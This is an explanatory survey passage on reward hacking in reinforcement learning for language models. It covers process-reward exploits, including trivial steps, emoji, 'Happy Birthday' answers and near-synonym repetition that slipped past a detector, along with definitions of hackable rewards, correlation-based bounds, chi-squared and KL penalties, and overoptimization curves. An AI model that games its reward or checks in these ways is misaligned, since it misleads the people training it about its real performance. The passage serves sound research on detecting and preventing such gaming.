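Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, so the total depends on the number of steps. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each step earns 0.1 times its score. A correct solution with four steps, each scored 0.9, earns 1.36. A step that only restates the question is hard to fault, so suppose it scores 0.95. Fifteen of these steps earn 1.43, more than the correct solution, without solving anything. Adding them to the correct solution raises its total to 2.79, although the answer is no better. If the weight on step scores is cut from 0.1 to 0.01, restatements alone can still earn more than the correct solution, but it takes 110 of them.

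In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on correctness plus summed step scores. The model learned to write very short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later steps containing only a word or an emoji. One such answer had a return of 146.42. Even the model's meaningless steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and every extra step with a positive score increased the return. The trained model was less accurate than one trained on correctness alone.

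Penalising length or dividing by it didn't fully solve the problem. With either correction, a reference solution still earned a higher return when Gao and colleagues repeated its last sentence often enough. Two other changes worked better, and both stabilised training. Clipping replaces each score with min(score − η, 0), so no step can earn a positive reward. With η = 0.9, a step scored 0.95 earns 0 and one scored 0.5 earns −0.4. The other change uses the difference between neighbouring scores, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

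### Valuing a solution by its worst remaining step

PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, replaces the sum with a minimum. If step w has the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 for t > w

Every step up to the worst one therefore gets the worst score. Later steps get zero because they can't change the minimum. Here is a made-up solution whose third step is wrong, with no discounting:

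| Step | Score | Return with a sum | Return with a minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Plan the solution | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2. Set up the equation | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 3. Solve it wrongly | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4. State the result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Before the algorithm subtracts a baseline, using the sum of the step scores as the reward makes planning more likely even though the answer is wrong. Using the minimum makes planning less likely, as a correctness reward would. Adding easy steps doesn't increase this reward, because the minimum stays the same.

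In practice, PURE rescales the scores and leaves the rest of the training code alone:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σⱼ exp(−r_j/T)

A small temperature T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the wrong step in the example keeps more than 99.9% of its reward and the others keep almost none. Adding up the rescaled scores then gives approximately the minimum. The policy update uses the advantage

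A_t = (v − v̄) + (G_t − b)

v is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and v̄ is the average over the other answers to the question. PURE leaves this part out when the problem has no reference answer. The baseline b comes from the step returns of the other answers.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it on about 8,000 maths problems. They compared three kinds of reward: step scores alone, correctness alone, and step scores plus correctness on a tenth of the problems. These are the average accuracies on five maths benchmarks:

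| Starting model | Before training | Step scores | Correctness | Step scores and 10% correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

(For step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper gives an average of 49.3%, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3%.)

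The combined reward did best on all three models while using about 800 reference answers instead of 8,000. But its five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from the AMC23 competition, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0% for each of the other two rewards. Across the other four benchmarks, the lead is less than a point. The leads on the other two models are smaller but depend less on AMC23. The table uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it doesn't show any later decline.

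The choice between summing the step scores and taking their minimum mattered far more than these differences. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, with or without the reference answers. By training step 80, accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below where it started. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500 as training on correctness alone.

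### The hacking that remained

Every PURE run that trained on step scores alone eventually failed. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plot, correctness fell sharply at about step 270 while the step reward rose. The language model had started to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for such a step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

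Taking the minimum step score also rewards the policy for writing fewer steps, whereas summing the scores rewards it for adding them. Suppose the scorer wrongly marks down 5% of sound steps, independently of one another. A sound ten-step solution then has no step marked down only about 60% of the time, while a single harmless sentence avoids being marked down 95% of the time.

The baseline created another loophole. An early version compared each answer with the average reward per step of the others, which penalised answers with more steps. The program split solutions at blank lines, so the model stopped writing blank lines and produced one long step. Averaging per token, over the maximum answer length, removed this incentive.

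Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found the same weakness in another process reward model. They trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems, using only step scores as the reward. When the reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

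Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, which estimates the chance of success, failed differently. When its final score was used as the reward, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. On new problems, rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what the policy had learned was style. The AIME problems were probably too hard for such a small policy to improve much under any reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that step scores can rise without better answers, but weak evidence about how often this happens on problems of suitable difficulty.

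### Paying for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success:

progress = P(success after the step) − P(success before it)

If a step is scored by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer, restating the question scores zero because it leaves that chance unchanged. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance itself, their policies learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a trivial step that still earned a positive reward.

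The chance of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. Using the policy being trained adds nothing, since the policy gradient already scores each step by that policy's own chance of success. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate policy, called the prover. The prover's success rate can't distinguish useful steps from useless ones if the prover is so weak that it fails wherever it starts, or so strong that it always succeeds.

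For example, suppose a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 10% to 20%. If the prover gets four attempts and needs only one success, its chance rises from 34% to 59%, which is a clearer signal. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 97% to nearly 100%. The prover must also broadly agree with the policy about which steps help, but it needn't be stronger than the policy. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was the best prover tested for training both itself and a 9-billion-parameter model.

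Adding a reward for progress to the outcome reward made both models over 7% more accurate than the outcome reward alone, and they learned five to six times faster. Earlier automated step scores had improved accuracy by only 1–2%.

Rewarding progress looks like potential-based shaping without discounting, where the potential is the prover's chance of success. If the update credited each step with all the progress that followed, a solution's total would be its correctness (1 or 0) minus the prover's chance of success at the start. This would only give correctness more weight, so the best policy would stay the same.

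But the update credits each step only with its own progress:

credit for a step = Q^π + α · progress under the prover

Q^π is the policy's chance of success after the step, and α is the weight on the prover's progress. Suppose one step leaves the policy with a 0.5 chance of success and doesn't change the prover's chance. Another leaves the policy with a 0.4 chance but raises the prover's by 0.3, because the prover can finish an approach that the policy can't. The second step gets more credit whenever α is above one third. Trying it may be useful if the policy later learns to finish that approach, but no theorem guarantees that it will. True shaping leaves the exact advantages unchanged, so the method can help exploration because it only partly matches shaping.

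Later methods keep the form of shaping but lose its guarantee in other ways. *TACO* (2026) measures whether a model can answer correctly before and after it uses a tool, and rewards the difference. Because this reward is applied under GRPO's normalisation, the paper presents the link to shaping as a soundness argument, not an invariance guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on length to discourage long stretches of reasoning that make little progress.

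### DeepSeek's decision and practice in 2026

DeepSeek decided against step scores for its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training pipeline.

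DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version, with rules that check the final answer and its format instead of scoring its reasoning steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that a capable model can learn long reasoning without step scores, but it doesn't show that step scores would have made the model worse. DeepSeek still considered step scores good for choosing among finished answers or guiding a search, and said that its failed attempts didn't rule out the approach.

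Most published training methods in 2026 resemble DeepSeek's. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all of them credit steps using the return of the whole answer, and that methods without a value network dominate. A reward for the final answer leaves the reasoning unconstrained. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and checked how much its answer changed. After training on correctness, the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model mattered less to its answers on 19 of 40 tasks. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and lets another model recover that answer improved both properties without reducing accuracy. A designer who wants people to be able to check the reasoning may therefore want to reward it even when accuracy doesn't require it.

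Researchers who use step rewards increasingly compute them by rule. *SHAPE* attributes this shift to the cost of labels and the risk of hacking. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, generating 1,170 computer tasks from hidden, complete solutions. In one task, an agent must build a database from six months of messy retail data. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with the correct intermediate results and returns a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. A stage can't score higher than the stages it depends on, and Φ falls if the agent destroys finished work.

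The changes in Φ add up to its final value, so the reward for a rollout is

R = (1 if the agent passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · Φ(final state)

Strict potential-based shaping would set the final potential to zero. Since every rollout also starts with Φ = 0, the shaping rewards would then sum to zero over each rollout and add nothing to the training signal in GRPO, which compares whole rollouts. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final value. In one group of eight rollouts, none passed, but the agents made different amounts of progress, so the group still produced a training signal.

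A passing rollout earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, but an agent that passes less often can still have a higher average reward. An agent that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that always stops at 60% progress averages 0.15 and never passes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible. To guard against easier exploits, they also accept a task only if 14 attempts to game its scorer all earn zero.

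Training on these tasks improved a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's results on the computing and maths part of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The share of problems it solved within five attempts rose to 28%, a relative increase of 65%, which matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The improvement reflects the new tasks as well as the progress reward.

### When step scores have improved accuracy

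The successful methods mostly combine a real outcome reward with step rewards whose total can't grow just because an answer has more steps. Neither is enough alone. Summed step scores failed for Gao and colleagues even though they also rewarded every correct answer. Training on PURE's minimum step score without reference answers raised accuracy for a while and then led to empty answers. Gating, covered in the previous section, also ties step scores to the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a version for programming, Posterior-GRPO, that rewards the reasoning only if the code runs successfully.

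The benefit also depends on how much information the outcome reward already provides. Step scores can distinguish between failures when every answer in a group is wrong, but they add less when the group contains both right and wrong answers. The evidence that step scores speed up learning is stronger than the evidence that they raise final accuracy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with PURE's step scores alone reached the same average accuracy sooner than training with correctness alone.

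Even a bounded step reward combined with reference answers can fail. In a PURE run on Qwen2.5-7B with step rewards at twice their usual weight, long and repetitive answers began to pass the correctness check at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving such answers no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself using near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed. Cheng and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the doubled weight, but the collapse shows that the outcome check must also be reliable.

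## How closely a heuristic must agree with the task

When nobody can compute the task reward r during training, the designer has only the heuristic reward h and must judge beforehand whether h agrees closely enough with r.

### Heuristics that never rank policies the wrong way round

The strictest requirement is that raising the heuristic return H can never lower the task return J. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

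J(π) < J(π′) and H(π) > H(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count, so h may ignore some differences that matter to r.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the task reward r gives 1 for each clean room. If the heuristic h gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from r. If h counts only the attic, it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, while r ranks them the other way, so the rewards are hackable.

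Even the first heuristic fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, gives H = 0.5 and J = 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen gives H = 0 and J = 1. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises H but lowers J. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies in any environment, h is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as r does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

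The reason is that a return is a weighted sum. If J is the average reward per step (the discounted total times 1 − γ), then

J(π) = Σ μ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

where the occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that π spends in state s taking action a. H is the same sum with h in place of r. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, some small shift in how the policy spends its time raises H and lowers J. For a single gradient step to be safe, the two gradients only have to be less than 90 degrees apart, but for every possible improvement in H to be safe, the angle would have to be zero.

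Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for h, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small shifts in every direction. If the set of policies is finite and includes at least two different behaviours, then for any r there is an unhackable h that doesn't simply copy r's ranking. But this result doesn't show whether a particular h qualifies, and a neural network's action probabilities vary continuously during training. Potential-based shaping meets the strict standard.

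Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. Lowering C's score in the three-answer example from 1.5 to 0.5 shows why. The correct answer A now has the highest score, so the policy with the highest H always gives it. But the rewards are still hackable under their definition, because always giving C has a higher H than giving A 40% of the time and B 60% (0.5 versus 0.4) but a lower J (0 versus 0.4).

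If H is hackable, some change to the policy raises H but makes the policy worse at the task, though training may never make that change. Skalse and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that learned rewards cannot be safely optimised because they are almost certainly hackable. Their advice to train on the learned reward in a controlled setting and then check the policy before deploying it is still sound.

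### Agreement on a trusted policy's behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a weaker condition, that h have a positive correlation ρ (written r in the paper) with r over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The two rewards can disagree by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches.

People usually design heuristics with typical behaviour in mind. In one of the paper's environments, a traffic simulator, the policy controls a few of the cars. The task is to keep commutes short, and the heuristic is average speed. When cars drive as people do, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed stops a car on the on-ramp indefinitely, so that the highway traffic never has to let anyone merge. Average speed rises, but the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

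Laidlaw and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the policy does worse at the task than the base policy. They call h hackable if a policy that maximises H has a lower J than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable.

The base policy is a natural threshold for harm, but using it as the threshold means that lost gains don't count as harm. In the three-answer example, J falls from 0.79 at s = 3.3 to 0.60 at s = 6. This isn't reward hacking under the new definition, because J is still above the base policy's 0.30. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also reject the best possible performance as a reference point for harm, since a policy can fall well short of it and still be useful. They use the outcome of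 deploying no agent as their threshold instead.

### A lower bound on task improvement

The correlation gives a guarantee about J, provided that the trained policy π never does anything the base policy π₀ would never do:

[J(π) − J(π₀)] / σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) · ( [H(π) − H(π₀)] / σ_h − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

Here σ_r and σ_h are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The left side is the improvement on the task, and the first term in the brackets is the improvement on the heuristic, both measured in standard deviations.

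The second term is a deduction for heuristic gains that may not be real. The factor √(1 − ρ²) measures how much of h's variation is unrelated to r. It is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99, 0.31 for 0.95 and 0.87 for 0.5. The χ² divergence measures how far the occupancy measure has moved:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_π₀(s, a) − 1

Despite the factor 1/ρ, a weaker correlation lowers the largest improvement the bound can guarantee for a given χ². Laidlaw and colleagues show that the right side can't exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ. That fraction is 0.72 for a correlation of 0.95 and 0.27 for 0.5.

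To prove the bound, we standardise both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract ρ times the standardised r from the standardised h. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π can change the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under π₀ times √χ². The heuristic gain therefore exceeds ρ times the task gain by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

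In the three-answer example, the starting correlation is 0.949, σ_r is 0.46 and σ_h is 0.47. At s = 3.3, H has risen by 0.69, or 1.45 standard deviations. The χ² divergence is 3.0, so the deduction is √(0.099 × 3.0), or 0.55. Subtracting 0.55 from 1.45, dividing by 0.949 and multiplying by 0.46 gives a guaranteed gain of 0.44.

| s | Heuristic gain, in standard deviations | χ² divergence | Guaranteed change in J | Actual change in J |
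| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.2 | +0.34 | +0.41 |
| 3.3 | 1.45 | 3.0 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| 6 | 1.87 | 16.2 | +0.29 | +0.30 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 68.3 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The guarantee is highest at about s = 3.6, where J is 0.79, almost exactly its peak. A designer could have found this stopping point without measuring the task reward on any trained policy.

The designer would still need to estimate the correlation ρ, which requires task rewards for a sample of the base policy's answers. If the sample misses C, the two rewards agree on every sampled answer, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the deduction disappears. Missing rare answers can therefore make the estimate of ρ much too high, which makes the bound unreliable.

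### Penalties based on the bound

Since σ_r and ρ don't depend on the policy, maximising the bound amounts to

maximise H(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_h√(1 − ρ²)

In the three-answer example, the policy that maximises this gives A about 92% of the time and C about 8%, so J is 0.92. Designers of language models more often penalise the KL divergence. For any weight on the KL penalty, the best policy lies on the path shown in the table, so J never exceeds 0.79.

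The two penalties differ in how they treat behaviour that was rare under the base policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, while χ² divergence averages the ratio itself (minus 1). At s = 10, C is 83 times as common as it was at the start. The logarithm of 83 is only 4.4, so KL penalizes an answer like C much less than χ² does.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy ratio directly for a robot or a simulated city. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), a method from Laidlaw and colleagues, estimates it with a second network trained to tell the policy's states and actions from those of the base policy. Each round, ORPO collects rollouts from both policies and updates this network. It then uses the network's estimate to compute a penalty, subtracts the penalty from the heuristic reward, and runs PPO on the result.

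### Results in five environments

Besides traffic control, Laidlaw and colleagues tested four other cases:

- In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the heuristic leaves out their political cost.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin. The task reward measures the patient's health risk, while the heuristic prioritises the cost of insulin.
- A language model with 1.4 billion parameters trains on the scores of a 70-million-parameter reward model. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the task reward.
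- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered, and the heuristic counts them.

The heuristic correlated with the task reward under the base policy in every environment. The table gives the median task return over five runs, and higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
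| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Heuristic, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states visited | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| χ² penalty on states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
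| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Task reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, policies trained on the heuristic did much worse than the base policy in every environment, so a positive correlation alone doesn't prevent this. The χ² penalty on states and actions closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the task reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but only 11% in the pandemic environment. In the tomato environment, it did better than training on the task reward, so the latter isn't a true upper limit.

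Penalising states and actions together did better than penalising actions alone in all four environments where the two differ, which is strong evidence for penalising both. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. χ² did better in all four environments when the penalty covered states and actions together, but KL did better in several of the other comparisons.

For the language model, the gains were small. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, the χ²-trained policy's answers beat the base policy's 52.8% of the time, and the KL-trained policy's answers beat them 51.5% of the time (medians over five runs). The five χ² runs ranged from 52.0% to 54.0%, while one KL run fell to 11.9%, so the main advantage of χ² here was its consistency.

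These results are also more favourable than a designer should expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the task reward to choose the best weight for each penalty. In traffic, a weight four times smaller than the best gave a return of −54.35 thousand for the χ² penalty on states and actions, almost as bad as no penalty. In glucose, a weight five times larger than the best gave −113.3 thousand, worse than the base policy. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the base policy, so errors in the estimated occupancy ratio are a likely cause of the glucose result.

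Someone who can't measure the task reward might start from the formula for λ. In the traffic, glucose and tomato environments, the best weight λ for the χ² penalty on states and actions was a fifth of σ_h, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.98. In the pandemic environment, the same rule gave a task reward of −12.18, barely better than the base policy's.

### When small changes in actions add up

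A penalty on actions can fail because small differences in actions can accumulate. In the glucose environment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes nearly the same actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited depends instead on the glucose levels.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects a family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and χ², however the designer scales them. For any correlation below 1, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but does worse at the task. The environment has a good state whose only exit leads to a bad state that the policy cannot leave. The heuristic swaps the values of these two states but is right about two others, which keeps its overall correlation positive.

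With γ = 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step, and the harmful policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities in that state is only 0.004, but the discounted share of time in the good state falls by a third and the share in the bad state rises by a third. As γ approaches 1, the difference in actions shrinks towards zero, while the change in time spent in each state barely shrinks.

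For a language model that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical if we treat the whole answer as one action. If we treat each token as an action, they are still identical for KL divergence, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where small changes early on can lead to very different situations later.

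### Rare errors of enormous size

KL penalties have another weakness, even when they apply to the states visited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the heuristic as the task reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that if errors make the heuristic heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have arbitrarily high H and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

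For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can answer normally most of the time and give an answer with an error above t in a fraction 10/t of cases. This adds at least 10 to the average heuristic reward, whatever t is:

| Size of error, t | Share of answers with such an error | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
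| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

A KL penalty would barely affect the second policy. Its normal answers are as good as the base policy's, so it isn't much worse at the task, but it is no better either, despite its much higher heuristic return.

A χ² penalty does prevent this if σ_h is finite, because the heuristic gain then cannot exceed σ_h√χ². With even heavier tails, σ_h is infinite and the correlation is undefined, so Laidlaw and colleagues' bound doesn't apply.

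Current reward models may not have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with Starling, a reward model of similar size, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average answer, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence while raising the average score by about 0.02. But they examined only two reward models, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

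Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the task reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the task reward has no upper limit, then J grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They think real errors probably aren't independent of quality, and known biases such as the preference for long answers support this. Light tails alone don't ensure that J rises. In the three-answer example, no score exceeds 1.5, yet J falls below its starting value when the KL penalty is too weak.

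### Accurate rewards that allow large losses or teach little

A learned reward model that fits its data well satisfies the correlation condition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of r, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. In the three-answer example, the mean squared error is 0.0225, about 11% of the variance of r, so the correlation is at least 0.89.

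Low error doesn't guarantee low regret, the gap in J between the best possible policy and the trained one. The policy with the highest H in this example always gives C, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. If the base policy gave C a thousand times less often, the mean squared error would be a thousand times smaller, but the regret would still be 1. A designer therefore can't use accuracy on held-out answers from the base policy to judge how hard it is safe to optimise a reward model. The bound accounts for this through the χ² divergence, which for a policy that always gives C is 99 if the base policy gives C 1% of the time, and about 100,000 if it gives C 0.001% of the time.

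A high correlation can also come from differences the policy can't control. Suppose a language model gets 90% of its answers right on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A reward model that scores answers only by the question's difficulty gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one. Its correlation with correctness is 0.8. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. Razin and colleagues' result on slow training, covered earlier, likewise depends on how much the scores vary among the policy's own answers. It makes sense to measure the correlation within each question as well as overall.

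Finally, the bound can rule out useful training. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where a policy could improve both returns, but no policy has a positive guarantee. This is their construction for a correlation of 0.5:

| Situation | Share under the base policy | Task reward | Heuristic reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice available, good action | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
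| Choice available, bad action | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| No choice | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

Always choosing the good action raises J from 0 to 0.67 and H from 0 to 0.33. Yet the bound only guarantees that J won't fall by more than 0.49, so maximising the bound leaves the base policy unchanged. The two rewards agree on which action is better, but the bound uses only the overall correlation, which the third row lowers.

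### Training against the worst compatible reward

Part of this caution is avoidable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every task reward that has correlation ρ with the heuristic under the base policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. If g is the heuristic gain in standard deviations, the guaranteed task gain, in units of σ_r, is

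ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

The main change is that this version subtracts g² from χ². A policy has to move some distance from the base policy to raise H, and this version deducts nothing for that part of the movement. The correlation alone can't give a better guarantee, because there is always a reward compatible with it that produces exactly this result.

In the three-answer example, the new guarantee is +0.49 at s = 3.3 and −0.13 at s = 10. These equal the actual changes because, with three answers, only two task rewards have the right mean, spread and correlation, and the real one is the worse of the two for both policies. The policy that maximises the new guarantee gives A 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the earlier objective. For the unavoidable third row, the guarantee improves from −0.49 to −0.33 but is still negative.

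Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO in the same five environments. They report better worst-case returns but only competitive task returns. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, because their method maximises the worst-case return. They also ran a more independent test in the traffic and pandemic environments, scoring each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlation levels. Their policies' returns were higher on average and less variable than ORPO's over a wide range of these levels.

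Some of the difference comes from how well the second network estimates the occupancy ratio. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO updated this network too few times per round, so its policies still visited states that the base policy never reached, where the correlation provides no guarantee. Training the network more improved ORPO's own worst-case results. Anyone using either method should therefore check how much time the trained policy spends in such states.

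Both methods still require knowing ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose. This avoids using the task reward, but the chosen value isn't an estimate of the real correlation. For a policy that raises H, assuming too low a correlation only makes the new guarantee more cautious, but assuming too high a correlation can make it false.

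A designer who knows which features matter can narrow the set of rewards further. A second version of the method assumes that the task reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known features such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The worst-case weights then show which features the policy is neglecting. This version did best when the features were right, but did worse when the real task reward depended on features missing from training.

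## How far to optimise a heuristic reward

Optimising a heuristic reward a little usually raises the task return J, but optimising it a lot can undo the gain. In the three-answer example, J peaked at s = 3.3 and later fell below its starting value. Penalties on KL or χ² divergence limit the optimisation, but the designer still has to decide how much to allow.

### Fitted curves for learned reward models

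Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how J changes as a language model is optimised further against a proxy reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3-series model against each proxy and used the 6-billion-parameter model's score as the task reward.

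They optimised either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the dose as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, they took the KL divergence to be log n − (n − 1)/n, which is strictly an upper bound, as Wahi notes. With J set to zero for the initial policy, two curves fitted the results:

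Best-of-n: J = d(α − βd)

PPO: J = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how much the early optimisation helps, and β sets how quickly further optimisation starts to hurt. Gao and colleagues connect them to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy wastes part of the optimisation. If the noise is independent of the task reward, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, the task reward rises by only half as much as the proxy score. But noise of this kind never makes J fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the proxy's unreliable scores for answers unlike those in its training data.

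The paper shows its fitted coefficients only in plots, so here is a PPO curve with made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.4:

| KL divergence | d | J |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where J = βd. It is fairly flat, so for any α and β, stopping at half the best KL divergence loses about 5% of the peak gain, and stopping at twice the best loses about 8%. The peak's position is harder to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. For example, lowering β by 10% can move the best KL divergence from 20 to 35 and raise the peak gain from 1.79 to 2.13.

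Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α for PPO hardly changed, so the peak came later and was higher. For best-of-n, the peak is at distance d = α/2β (a caption in the paper mislabels this as the maximum score), and its height is α²/4β. More training data for the reward model also helped, though the coefficients showed no clear trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did barely better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, but one pass over 8,000 was much better.

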